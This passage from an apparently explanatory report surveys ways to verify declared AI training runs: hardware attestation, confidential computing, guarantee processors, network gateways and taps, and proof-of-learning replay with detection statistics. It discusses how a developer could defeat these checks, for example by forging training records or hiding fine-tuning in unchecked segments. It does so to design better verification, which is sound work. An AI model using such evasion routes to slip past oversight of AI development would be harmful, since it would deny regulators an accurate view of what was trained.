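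These protections are weakest against a government that can take its chips apart. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat them, and relies on inspectors finding the damage. A government might also persuade the chipmaker to add a secret way to turn off the snapshots, which inspecting the outside of a chip would not reveal. Shavit recommends open designs for the chip's security components so that other governments can examine them. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

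*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a separate secure processor that could save snapshots of an AI chip's memory. The processor would sit beside the chip, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

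*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working prototype, built for ordinary software, that commits to the weights, optimizer data and training data at every step. Hashing all the weights each time would be too slow, so the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the small summary that results. A change that left the summary intact would have to affect many weights at once. The software also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check them, and includes each record in the next one's hash so that nobody can remove or reorder records.

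Liu and Sharma tested the software on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest test, training took at most 19% longer and used 11% more memory. With the same slowdown, the declared run would take 53 days instead of 44.5, but tests on two chips don't show how the software would perform on 4,096. In a separate experiment, they tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its summary, and the software detected every altered version they reported.

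The result shows that developers can make frequent commitments with acceptable overhead, at least for small models. It provides less evidence about whether the commitments would work against a determined government. The software runs on the developer's own machines, and the practical version relies on a deliberately obscured program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't copy or modify. A developer could also train a second model on other chips without running the software. Shavit's random inspections are meant to catch this kind of cheating.

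## Recording the computation with attested chips and network taps

Checkpoints and memory snapshots record a training run at separate moments. A verifier could also collect evidence while the computation runs. The chips can sign statements about the code and files they load, and separate devices can record the data that passes through the network. Either method could connect the declared files to the 4,096 chips, which the developer's own hashes do not do.

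Baker and colleagues treat signed statements from chips and recordings from the network as two of six "layers" of verification. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, intelligence gathering, and physical sensors such as power meters. To verify compliance with a rule, a layer has to show four things: that the declared training happened as declared, that it complied with the rule, that the developer's known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually do all of this alone, so a flaw in one would not ruin the others. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, and large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could keep a violation within a small, loyal group,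 and future projects may need fewer engineers if AI does more of the work.

### How a chip attests to its software

An attestation is a statement signed with a key inside the hardware about what the hardware has loaded. NVIDIA fuses the H100's keys into the chip at the factory, as Ansari describes. A typical attestation then works like this:

1. When the chip starts, it refuses to load firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Engineers call this secure boot.
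2. The chip hashes the firmware and settings it has loaded. These hashes are known as measurements.
3. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip adds it to the measurements and signs the whole report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate for the key, then the signature, and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.

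A report that passes shows that a genuine chip was running approved firmware when it signed the report. If that firmware takes memory snapshots, for example, the verifier has a reason to rely on them. But the report covers only that moment, and the verifier needs the approved firmware to run for all 44.5 days. Baker and colleagues suggest sending requests at random times with a short deadline to answer. They also suggest a counter inside the chip that can only go up, and that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware.

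Confidential computing extends this protection from firmware to programs and data. A program runs in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the rest of the machine's software can't read or change. The signed report includes a hash of the program. Two parties who don't trust each other can therefore agree on a program in advance, encrypt their files so that only this program can open them, and receive a signed result. A developer could supply its weights this way, and a regulator could supply its test questions. The program might output only "pass" or "fail", to protect the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tested such confidential evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

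Scher and Thiergart suggest using the same feature to check that a regulator is testing the right model. The hardware would attest to a hash of the weights once during training or public use, and again during the evaluation. If the hashes differed, the developer would need to explain why.

### What current AI chips leave out

An H100's attestation report covers the chip's identity, firmware and security settings. It contains no hash of the weights or training data, because the chip treats both as ordinary numbers in its memory. To include these hashes, developers have to build a chain in which the AI chip attests to its own firmware, the server's main processor attests to the program that controls the training, and this program hashes the files it reads and writes.

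The chain also has to cover the whole cluster. Ansari, citing a 2024 paper, reports that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that use several chips at once. NVIDIA has since announced support for all the chips in a server or rack. But at eight chips per server, the declared run would use 512 servers, and a verifier would need matching reports from all of them.

People with physical access to the hardware have defeated some of these systems. Intel and AMD, which make the processors most servers use, do not design the protections to prevent such attacks. That is reasonable for customers who mostly worry about hostile software on a rented machine, but it is a serious problem for a verifier, because the developer owns the machines and can open them. The verifier would therefore need seals, cameras or inspections as well as signatures.

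### Attesting to properties of data and models

Developers often publish a "model card", a short document that describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. Readers have to take the developer's word for it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system that backs the entries in such a card with attestations. It runs four kinds of program in enclaves:

- A dataset program reads the training data and calculates a property, such as the ratio of men to women in a set of records. It signs the result together with a hash of the dataset.
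- A training program takes the dataset, the model's architecture and the training settings, and trains the model itself. It signs hashes that link these inputs to the finished weights.
- A testing program runs the model on a set of test questions, and signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test set.
- An inference program answers a single question, and signs hashes of the question, the model and the answer.

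The verifier connects these statements by matching their hashes. If the dataset hash in the first statement also appears in the second, the model was trained on a dataset with the attested property. If the model hash in the second also appears in the third, the score belongs to that model. The verifier can link the training data to a single answer without seeing the data or the weights.

This addresses the semantic gap directly, because the signed facts are about data and test scores instead of operations and bytes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a regulator could approve a dataset program that applied the biology filter from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and counted the documents with two or more terms from the list. The attestation would prove the count, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the list was a good way to recognise hazardous text.

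Duddu and colleagues assume that the developer controls everything on the machine except the enclave, including the operating system. The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer that certifies the enclave's keys. The verifier also needs someone to examine each program and confirm what its signature means, since an enclave signs a program's output whether or not the program is well written. For facts that can't be calculated from a file, such as where the data came from or whether a test set is suitable, the verifier needs a certificate from an organisation it trusts.

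They tested the system on one server with an Intel processor. The six models had between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters, and learned tasks such as predicting income from census records and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The declared model is almost 5,000 times larger than the largest test model. The experiment shows that the chain of hashes works when one machine does all the training. In the running case, thousands of chips would each hold a fragment of the model, and the system would also have to attest to how they worked together.

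### Certificates for a whole cluster

Baker and colleagues outline how attestation might cover a large run. When the developer loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory and network packets will hold the weights and the data. Attested system software on the chips and processors checks this declaration against the code and the movement of data, then signs a certificate for the job. The software could also run the regulator's tests, or sign a log that the verifier examines later on a trusted cluster, an isolated set of machines that both sides accept. Open-source software can already produce a limited version of these certificates, but reliably finding the weights and data in a large job remains difficult.

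The verifier also has to make sure that it sees every certificate, since a developer could withhold some. One solution is for each chip to keep a running count of the certificates it has signed, which the developer can't reduce. Another is for each certificate to state the chip-hours it covers. The 4,096 chips run for about 4.4 million chip-hours in 44.5 days, so if the certificates add up to only 4 million, the developer has to explain the missing 9% or so. The chips would also have to check one another's certificates to keep machines without the required software out of the run.

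All of this depends on the chip's design as well as its software. Rival governments may not trust the same chipmaker, and a government that distrusts NVIDIA has little reason to believe a report signed with NVIDIA's keys. Baker and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could disclose the design and the verifier could compare it with real chips. Inspectors would strip a random sample of chips one layer at a time and scan each layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the sampled chips.

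If the check found a hardware flaw, a software update often couldn't fix it, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think on-chip evidence could be the most precise kind, but they conclude that current and next-generation chips are unlikely to be secure enough against a determined government.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The separate processor that Scher and Thiergart described for memory snapshots would avoid some of these problems. Petrie and colleagues called it a "guarantee processor" in their 2024 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. All data going into or out of the AI chip passes through it. Ansari says the processor could therefore also count operations, hash the training data, and sign records of how the developer trained the model. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the processor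 would erase its keys.

The word "flexible" refers to the rules, which the parties could change by updating the processor's software. Because the guarantee processor doesn't have to be fast at training, its designers could keep it simple and prioritize security. Petrie and colleagues recommend starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips.

They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. Reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if a second processor handled all its traffic. In the running example, each chip sends 4.3 gigabytes of gradients every second, so even a small delay in each exchange could add days to the run.

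FlexHEG could be used for enforcement as well as verification. The same processor could block a forbidden job, or stop working unless a group of governments kept renewing its licence. But a country might reasonably refuse to install hardware that lets others switch off its data centres.

### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Baker and colleagues group FlexHEG with network taps, which record data as it passes between machines. The simplest place for a tap is the edge of the data centre, where a few cables carry all the traffic in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a "Secure Gateway Device" at this position. The device is meant to make it infeasible for a developer to do secret work in the data centre and get the results out through the monitored cables.

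Data from outside usually arrives encrypted, and equipment at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The gateway sits just behind this equipment, so it handles readable content. It puts the technical part of each packet into a standard form, passes the packet on, and hashes the content. Only the hash goes to the verifier, and the developer must keep the content for as long as the agreement requires. If the developer also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version, and the developer saves the keys so that a trusted cluster can decrypt it later.

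Months later, the verifier can pick any hash and demand the data it was computed from. The developer sends that data to the trusted cluster, along with whatever the cluster needs to repeat the computation.

#### Avoiding a jointly trusted processor

A device like this seems to need a processor both sides trust. The verifier worries that the developer will forge the hashes, and the developer worries that the verifier's equipment will send out secrets. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found no single technique can give enough assurance that a capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip.

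The proposed solution is for each side to use its own equipment and monitor the other's. The verifier owns the processor that calculates the hashes. The developer installs an optical splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes out. The splitter is a passive piece of glass that diverts some of the light into a second fibre. It contains no software and can't alter the message. The developer has the original content, so it can calculate the hashes itself and check that nothing else is going to the verifier. The hashes also pass through a device that the developer controls, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that they come out unchanged.

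Some parts of a packet have to be random for ordinary security reasons, and neither the developer nor the verifier should be able to choose them. The two sides therefore generate the random numbers together. Each commits to a binary number, and then both reveal their numbers. The result has a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 0110 from the developer and 1010 from the verifier give 1100. If one side picked its number at random, the other can't influence the result.

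#### Capture, replay and judgement

Cankaya and colleagues separate three tasks. The gateway captures evidence, a trusted cluster replays the computation to check whether the declared inputs produce the recorded outputs, and someone then judges whether the computation complied with the rules. Their design covers only the first task. A perfect set of hashes would show that the developer had kept an honest record of its traffic, but the traffic could still have come from a forbidden model.

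The verifier doesn't need to replay everything. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the verifier tests $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$1 - (1 - p)^k$

With 3,200 tests, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting a developer that falsified one record in a thousand. If the developer falsified one in a hundred, 300 tests give a 95% chance. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, so a larger data centre wouldn't need more. These figures are correct only if replaying a false record always reveals that it is false, which is hard to ensure because honest computations don't always repeat exactly.

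The two sides also have to agree on how much data each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the trusted cluster has to replay both questions to check it. If a single hash covered a month of traffic, the cluster would have to replay the whole month. But if each hash covers very little data, the verifier might guess the text from its hash.

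Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed to record the traffic of a data centre with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second. They deliberately made the estimate pessimistic by assuming that each token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. Saving only the tokens would take far less space. With the formatting, the traffic comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The hard drives for a year of traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. If the gateway hashed every packet separately, the verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes of hashes, but hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce this to 2 petabytes.

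#### The gateway in a training run

These figures are for a data centre that answers users' questions. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for this case, in which nearly every computation sends an answer out. Training produces much less outside traffic. In the running case, about 60 terabytes of training data might come in and a 140-gigabyte model go out. Three large hard drives could hold all of it. The gradients, which make up most of the traffic in training, never reach the gateway.

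The gateway's hashes would still record which files arrived before and during the run, and which model left afterwards. A regulator could use them to check that the model it was evaluating was the one that had left the data centre, which would make it harder for the developer to submit a doctored copy. But the hashes would not show which of the files the chips had trained on, or that the outgoing model came from the 44.5 days of training.

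Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues tested part of the design in a software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, about 1/8,000 of the traffic in their large example. Speed is probably not a fundamental obstacle, because stock exchanges already use specialised taps that record up to 400 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hashing the traffic would take about 13% of the capacity of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. It is harder to ensure that no other connection leads out of the building. They assume that physical monitoring will do this but don't explain how.

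### Taps inside the cluster

A verifier has to record the traffic between the chips to learn what they did with the files. Baker and colleagues compare tapping the network between servers with tapping the links between individual chips. The table also includes the gateway.

| Position of the tap | Data rate | What it can record | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | About 40 GB/s for 100,000 chips answering questions | Files and answers that enter or leave | Low: the verifier receives only hashes |
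| Between servers | About 100 GB/s per tap | Gradients and other results that servers exchange | High: the data can contain pieces of the model |
| Between individual chips | 1 TB/s or more per tap | Nearly everything the chips exchange | Highest, and engineers would have to redesign the hardware |

A tap between chips would give the best view, but building one would mean modifying some of the industry's fastest and most closely guarded technology. NVIDIA's NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. The equipment that connects servers is slower, more standardised and easier to replace. In the running case, tapping each server would take 512 devices, and tapping each chip would take 4,096. Tapping every AI chip in the world would take millions.

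Taps between servers would record the gradients from each training step, which depend on the weights at that step and on the text the chips were processing. If the verifier repeats a step with the declared checkpoint and text and gets nearly the same gradients as the tap recorded, that is strong evidence that the chips trained that model on that text. Neither a power meter nor the gateway can link the computation to a particular model and text. Baker and colleagues include gradient comparisons among the checks that could support a replay of training.

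Storing the data is a serious obstacle. The 4,096 chips send about 17.6 terabytes of gradients a second, or 68 million terabytes over the whole run. The hard drives alone would cost about €1.2 billion at the prices Cankaya and colleagues use, so the taps would have to record a random sample. Saving one step in a thousand would cut that cost to about €1.2 million and leave 3,840 steps to choose from. The taps could also send the verifier only hashes of the sampled data, while the developer keeps the data itself. The trusted cluster could then check the data against its hash and compare it with the replay, allowing for small rounding differences.

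Baker and colleagues propose that the taps log samples of the programs that servers send to the chips, as well as the data. The verifier would re-run some of these programs on a trusted cluster to check that they do what the developer claims. It would then have to show that the logged fragments came only from the declared training code. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to try this: predicting the fragments from the declared code, or reconstructing the code from the fragments. Neither is a solved problem. Cankaya and colleagues say they are also working on taps inside the cluster.

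### Attestation and taps compared

If both worked perfectly, attestation would give the verifier a more complete answer than a tap, with less effort. In a system like Laminator, the program that trains the model also signs a record linking the dataset, the settings and the finished model, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat any of the work. A tap shows that certain data crossed a particular cable at a particular time, and the verifier has to use replay to find out what computation produced the data.

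The methods also differ in what the verifier has to trust. With attestation, it relies on the chipmaker's keys and design, on the people who examined the signing programs, and on nobody having tampered with the chips. With the gateway, each side relies on its own equipment and on the guards and cameras that watch the building. Taps between servers are an intermediate case. Baker and colleagues expect both sides to inspect these devices and agree on their design, which is easier for a simple recorder than for an AI chip with billions of transistors.

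Attestation is further along than the gateway, since companies already sell it to cloud customers. Ansari thinks governance tools could build on this technology in the near term, but that a version able to withstand a hostile government still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. The gateway is still only a design, but it uses familiar components and would work with chips already installed. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. A version fit for an international agreement would take longer, because security experts would have to try to break it.

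Attestation is the better choice for a domestic regulator and a mostly cooperative company. Both probably trust the chipmaker already, and the company would take a large risk by tampering with its own hardware. Between rival governments, the gateway is more credible because neither side has to trust the other's processors.

Attested chips and network taps can be used together, but this takes some planning. Confidential computing encrypts the data that chips exchange, so a tap's recording can't be used for a replay unless the developer hands over the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing the keys only to chips that the developer supervises. Alternatively, the developer could turn confidential computing off for most of the run and use it for occasional tests on a small part of the cluster.

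## Re-running parts of the training record

Hashes fix the contents of the checkpoints from the 44.5-day run, but they don't show that training on the declared data turns one checkpoint into the next. A verifier can test this by loading a checkpoint, training on the data the developer says came next, and comparing the result with the following checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take another $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the verifier repeats only some of the training segments between consecutive checkpoints.

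Berghoff proposed this kind of partial check in 2020. The right number of checkpoints depends on how much computing each segment takes and how much storage each checkpoint needs. Checking more segments takes more computing but gives the verifier more assurance. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed the idea into a complete protocol and named it. They intended it for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking the work of outside computers hired for part of a training run.

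### The four-part record

In their protocol, the developer's record has four parts, all in the order of the training steps:

- the weights, saved every $k$ steps
- the numbers of the training items in each batch
- a hash of each batch's items
- everything else that someone would need to repeat the run, such as the learning rate, architecture, optimizer and loss function

The number $k$ is the checkpoint interval. The developer builds the record while it trains the model:

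1. It generates random starting weights by a declared method, or loads an earlier model that has its own record.
2. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), it assigns the training items to batches.
3. At every step, it updates the weights and records the batch's item numbers, the hash of those items, and the current settings.
4. Every $k$ steps, it also saves the weights.
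5. When training ends, it encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date.

The hashes let the developer keep its data private until the verifier asks for a particular batch. Training is unchanged apart from the extra record-keeping.

### How the verifier tests the record

The verifier then works through the record as follows:

1. It checks the signature and decrypts the record.
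2. It tests whether the starting weights look random. If the run started from an earlier model, it checks that model's record instead.
3. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. In each epoch, it selects the $Q$ segments with the largest movements.
5. For each of these, it obtains the data, compares the data with the hashes, loads the segment's first checkpoint and repeats the $k$ steps.
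6. It accepts the segment if

$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$

where $W'_{t+k}$ is the verifier's result, $W_{t+k}$ is the developer's checkpoint, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $\delta$ is the tolerance for numerical differences. One failed segment is enough to reject the whole record.

The test of the starting weights matters because a record could otherwise begin with weights that had already been through undeclared training. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the weights in each layer with the distribution that the declared method should produce. Let $F(x)$ be the share of weights that should be below a number $x$, and $F_n(x)$ the share that actually are. The test measures the largest gap between them:

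$D = \max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)|$

Suppose half the weights in a layer of a million should be below zero, but 51% are. The gap is then at least 0.01. Chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.0016 only 1% of the time, so the verifier would reject the starting weights.

The test is sensitive. In experiments on two image classifiers, it detected training after an average of seven steps for one model and a single step for the other, when both were still barely better than guessing. A verifier would need a stricter cutoff for a large language model, because testing 500 matrices at the 1% level would produce about five failures by chance even if the record were accurate.

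The verifier picks the largest movements because honest training moves the weights in small steps. Jia and colleagues tried this rule on records that contained one false transition among thousands of steps. The false transition was much larger than any real update, so checking the largest movement in each epoch would have found it, while checking one random step in each epoch would have had only a 1 in 390 chance. They acknowledge that a developer who knows the rule can plan around it, and suggest adding some random checks and testing the model's performance at intervals.

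### What the record and the check cost

Let $E$ be the number of epochs, $S$ the number of steps in each epoch, $|W|$ the size of a checkpoint, and $C$ the computing needed for one step. Then

$\text{storage} = \dfrac{ES}{k}\,|W| \qquad\qquad \text{verification} = E \cdot Q \cdot k \cdot C$

Training takes $E \cdot S \cdot C$ of computing, so the verifier repeats a fraction $Qk/S$ of it. Doubling the checkpoint interval halves the storage but doubles the computing needed to check the same number of segments. A developer that keeps its data private until the verifier asks for it also has to store the dataset.

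The amount of data the verifier sees depends on the number of epochs. If the dataset has size $|D|$ and every item is equally likely to come up, the expected amount is

$|D|\left[1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}\right]$

In the experiments on image classifiers, $E$ was 200 and $S$ was 390. With a checkpoint every 12 steps and one check per epoch, the verifier would repeat only 3% of the training but see 99.8% of the images at least once. If the declared run used its data only once ($E = 1$), repeating 2% of the run would reveal 2% of the data, or about 300 billion tokens. That protects the developer's secrets better, but the verifier learns less about what the dataset contains.

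### How closely a re-run matches

Because of rounding, even an honest re-run rarely produces exactly the same weights. To find out how much this matters, Jia and colleagues trained two networks on 50,000 small pictures each. ResNet-20 learned to sort its pictures into 10 categories, and ResNet-50 into 100.

They repeated the training with the same starting weights and batches, then measured the distance between the resulting weights and those from the original run. For comparison, they measured the distance between two independently trained models. An error of 1 means the repeated run ended as far from the original as an unrelated model would. The table gives the results for ResNet-20.

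| How they repeated the training | Error |
|---|---|
| The whole run, from start to finish | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with software settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 |
| One step at a time, each from the original weights | 0.001 |

A verifier who repeated the entire run would therefore learn almost nothing from comparing the final weights. Jia and colleagues also proved that if every step adds independent noise of the same kind, the uncertainty about the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. In practice, the number of paths the weights could take grows exponentially. Restarting each segment from the developer's own checkpoint stops the differences from building up.

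The special software settings slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch worked better for ResNet-20 and required no more checkpoints than developers commonly keep.

The tolerance $\delta$ has to be larger than the biggest error in an honest record and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. The results for short segments show a wide gap between these limits, but they come from image classifiers much smaller than the declared model. The tolerance also depends on the hardware, architecture, data and segment length, so the verifier would have to measure it again for a 70-billion-parameter model.

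A tolerance that is slightly too tight would cause false accusations. If each honestly reported segment passes 99.9% of the time, an honest developer passes all 20 of 20 checks about 98% of the time, but all 300 of 300 checks only about 74% of the time. The probabilities also multiply when a model builds on an earlier model with its own record, so long chains of fine-tuned models are harder to verify.

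### Random checks in the running case

Suppose the developer divides the declared run into 1,000 segments. Each has 3,840 steps, takes about 64 minutes, and covers 15 billion tokens. The verifier picks 20 at random and repeats them, which takes 2% of the training compute, or $1.26 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The repeats would occupy all 4,096 chips for about 21 hours, or a separate cluster of 512 H100s for about a week.

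As with the gateway's records, the chance of picking at least one false segment is approximately $1 - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the fraction of false segments and $n$ is the number of re-runs. With 20 re-runs, the chance is 88% if a tenth of the segments are false, but only 18% if one in a hundred is. The table shows how the chance changes with more re-runs, taking into account that the verifier never picks the same segment twice.

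| Segments repeated | Share of training compute | 100 false segments | 10 false segments | 1 false segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 300 | 30% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 30% |

These figures assume that repeating a false segment always reveals it. Even if it does, 20 checks would give good evidence that most of the run was as declared, but poor evidence that all of it was. Ten segments contain 150 billion tokens, and fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the main run's compute. A developer could therefore teach the model a dangerous skill in a part of the run that the verifier would probably not check.

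The verifier would be more likely to detect the undeclared text if it were spread evenly through the run. The record of every segment would then be slightly false, and re-running any one segment could reveal the discrepancy if the text's effect on the weights exceeded the tolerance.

Checks take much less computing when the segments are shorter. With 10,000 segments instead of 1,000, each re-run takes a tenth as much computing. The verifier could re-run 300 segments using 3% of the training compute and have a 95% chance of catching a record that is false in 1% of its segments.

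The drawback is storage. A run with 1,000 segments needs 1,001 checkpoints, counting the starting weights. At 980 gigabytes each, they take up about one petabyte. At the hard-drive prices in the earlier estimate for the network gateway, one petabyte costs about €18,000 and ten petabytes about €180,000. The 4,096 chips would cost about $123 million at $30,000 each, so the price of the drives is not a good reason to keep fewer checkpoints. Copying a checkpoint every few minutes without delaying the training may be a bigger problem.

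Liu and Sharma object that checkpointing and replay demand too many resources from both the developer and the verifier. Their own software uses the shortest possible segments, repeating single steps chosen at random during training. It repeats 1% of steps, so if a developer falsified 300 steps, or five minutes of the declared run, there would be a 95% chance of a check on at least one of them. Their method is better than replay only if the developer can't tamper with the software and accepts a slowdown of up to 19%. Twenty re-runs on a separate cluster would be equivalent to a 2% slowdown and wouldn't depend on software the developer controls.

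### Why the original scheme proved insecure

Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a record for an existing model would take at least as much computing as honest training. They supported this claim with experiments on small networks but stated part of it only as a conjecture. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) pointed out that the original check had no formal security analysis and showed that a false record could pass it with less computing than honest training takes. Three features of the scheme help explain why.

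A verifier who accepts small differences between an honest record and its re-run must also accept differences of the same size in a false record, and these can add up over many segments. A tighter tolerance would allow only smaller deviations, but if it were too tight, it would reject honest developers' records too.

Many different training records can produce the same weights, or weights close enough to pass the check. Each update depends on a gradient averaged over a whole batch, and different batches can have the same average. A successful re-run therefore shows that the declared data could have moved the weights from one checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't strictly prove that the developer used that data.

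The start of the run is also hard to check. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks how the starting weights are distributed, but weights can have the right distribution without coming from a fresh random start. Shavit's rule that the starting weights must come from a short seed is much safer, because it lets the verifier compare every value.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) argues more generally that a proof-of-learning scheme can hardly combine perfect security, efficient verification and a controllable level of difficulty. It therefore relaxes the security requirement and relies on incentives to keep the developer honest. That may be enough when somebody pays others to do training work on their own computers, since they have little reason to cheat if cheating isn't profitable. But a government that wants to hide a forbidden model may be willing to lose money on the deception.

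### Proof-of-training-transcript

The regulator's problem differs from the ownership disputes that Jia and colleagues had in mind. Shavit therefore defines a stricter test, called proof-of-training-transcript. The verifier wants to know whether the developer's training transcript is the original one or very close to it. The definition has four parts:

- The verifier must accept a true transcript with a probability above $1 - \delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is small.
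- A transcript counts as false if its data or settings differ from the true ones by at least an agreed amount. For the data, this could be the number of items that someone would have to add or remove.
- The test is "$J$-efficient" if the verifier can carry it out in at most $J$ units of computing time.
- The test is "$F$-hard" if nobody can produce, in less than $F$ units of time, a false transcript that passes with a probability above $1 - \delta_2$.

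In the running case, 20 re-runs would make $J$ about 2% of the training compute. If a tenth of the segments were false and every re-run of a false segment revealed it, the transcript would pass 12% of the time, so the chance of detection would be 88%. But the developer might be able to construct false segments that pass a re-run, and $F$ is the amount of computing this would take. No one knows how large $F$ is for a model of this size, so 88% is an upper limit on the chance of detecting a developer determined to cheat.

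Proof-of-training-transcript appears to be strictly harder to achieve than proof-of-learning, for two reasons. The first is that the cheater knows more. In an ownership dispute, a thief has the finished weights but no record of how they were trained, so must invent a complete history. A developer that trained the model itself has the true history and may need to change only the part that breaks the rule. The rest of the transcript is genuine and passes every test.

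The other reason is how much a cheater would spend. Jia and colleagues counted a false record as a successful attack only if it cost less than honest training, because a thief who had to spend more could train a new model instead. Shavit considers a developer that might pay double the cost of training to hide a violation. A secure test would have to make deception cost many times as much as the original run.

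A snapshot from one chip covers only a shard of the model, about one sixty-fourth of the weights in the running case. The developer might try to explain that shard with a transcript for a different model that happened to contain it. Shavit expects, from intuition rather than proof, that this would be about as hard as falsifying the whole transcript, because the gradients for a shard depend on the layers around it.

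The verifier has an advantage because the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests it will face. Shavit suggests that verifiers could build up secret collections of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its detection methods secret. The verifier could also ask follow-up questions, for instance by requesting extra checkpoints within a segment and checking that the loss falls from one to the next. The developer would compute these checkpoints on its own chips, leaving less work for the trusted cluster that both sides have to maintain.

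### Making re-runs match exactly

A re-run doesn't always give exactly the same weights, which causes much of the difficulty. The differences come mainly from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it calculates $(1000 - 1000) + 0.4$, it gets 0.4. If it calculates $1000 + (-1000 + 0.4)$, it first rounds −999.6 to −1,000 and then gets zero. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time and compute millions of such sums in every training step.

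Chips with different numbers of cores or amounts of memory split these sums differently. Arun and colleagues note that results can change even on one chip if the software arranges the same numbers differently in memory. Their RepOps library avoids this by rewriting common machine learning operations, including functions such as exponentials and sines, so that every chip does the arithmetic in the same order.

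Different chips can also generate different random numbers from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a scheme in which the developer and an auditor train with the same random seed, and the developer keeps a log for the auditor. The scheme reproduced training runs between every pair of three NVIDIA chips from different generations. But when its software generated random numbers from the same seed on five types of chip, the lists matched only up to a length of 40,960 numbers, and at 40,961 the oldest chip gave a different list.

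*OPEN-1B* (2026) trained a complete language model in an exactly repeatable way, using RepOps to make every operation give identical bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips. Its software feeds in the data in the same order regardless of the number of machines, and a single device can reproduce the exchanges that originally took place between many chips. The project released its training data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step on a consumer machine.

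To get this exactness, *OPEN-1B* used matrix multiplications that ran several times slower than standard 16-bit ones. If the declared run were three times slower, it would take about 134 days instead of 44.5. Few commercial developers would accept that delay unless the law required it.

*CertiSum* (2026) suggests that the overhead can be much lower for training in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. Multiplying numbers with so few digits gives short products, which a chip can often add in 32-bit arithmetic without rounding. The sum is then the same in any order. *CertiSum* checks in advance whether a sum can avoid rounding and uses a special exact method when it can't. The weights were identical bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and across different ways of dividing the work among chips.

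Training with this method was often faster than ordinary training in a 16-bit format, though the comparison somewhat favors the method because it uses 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster to begin with. The method also wouldn't help with the declared run, which used mainly 16-bit arithmetic. But it shows that making training exactly repeatable doesn't always slow it down much, and it would let a verifier use chips from a different manufacturer than the developer's.

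With exact repetition, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. The developer can delete some checkpoints and recreate them later from earlier ones. Finding different data that lead to the same weights also becomes much harder when the match has to be perfect, although none of these projects proves that it is impossible. The verifier would still have to check the starting weights and pick enough segments to have a good chance of finding a false one.

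### SciCheck

*SciCheck*, the system for checking scientists' training runs, combines re-runs with a statistical test of the entire training record:

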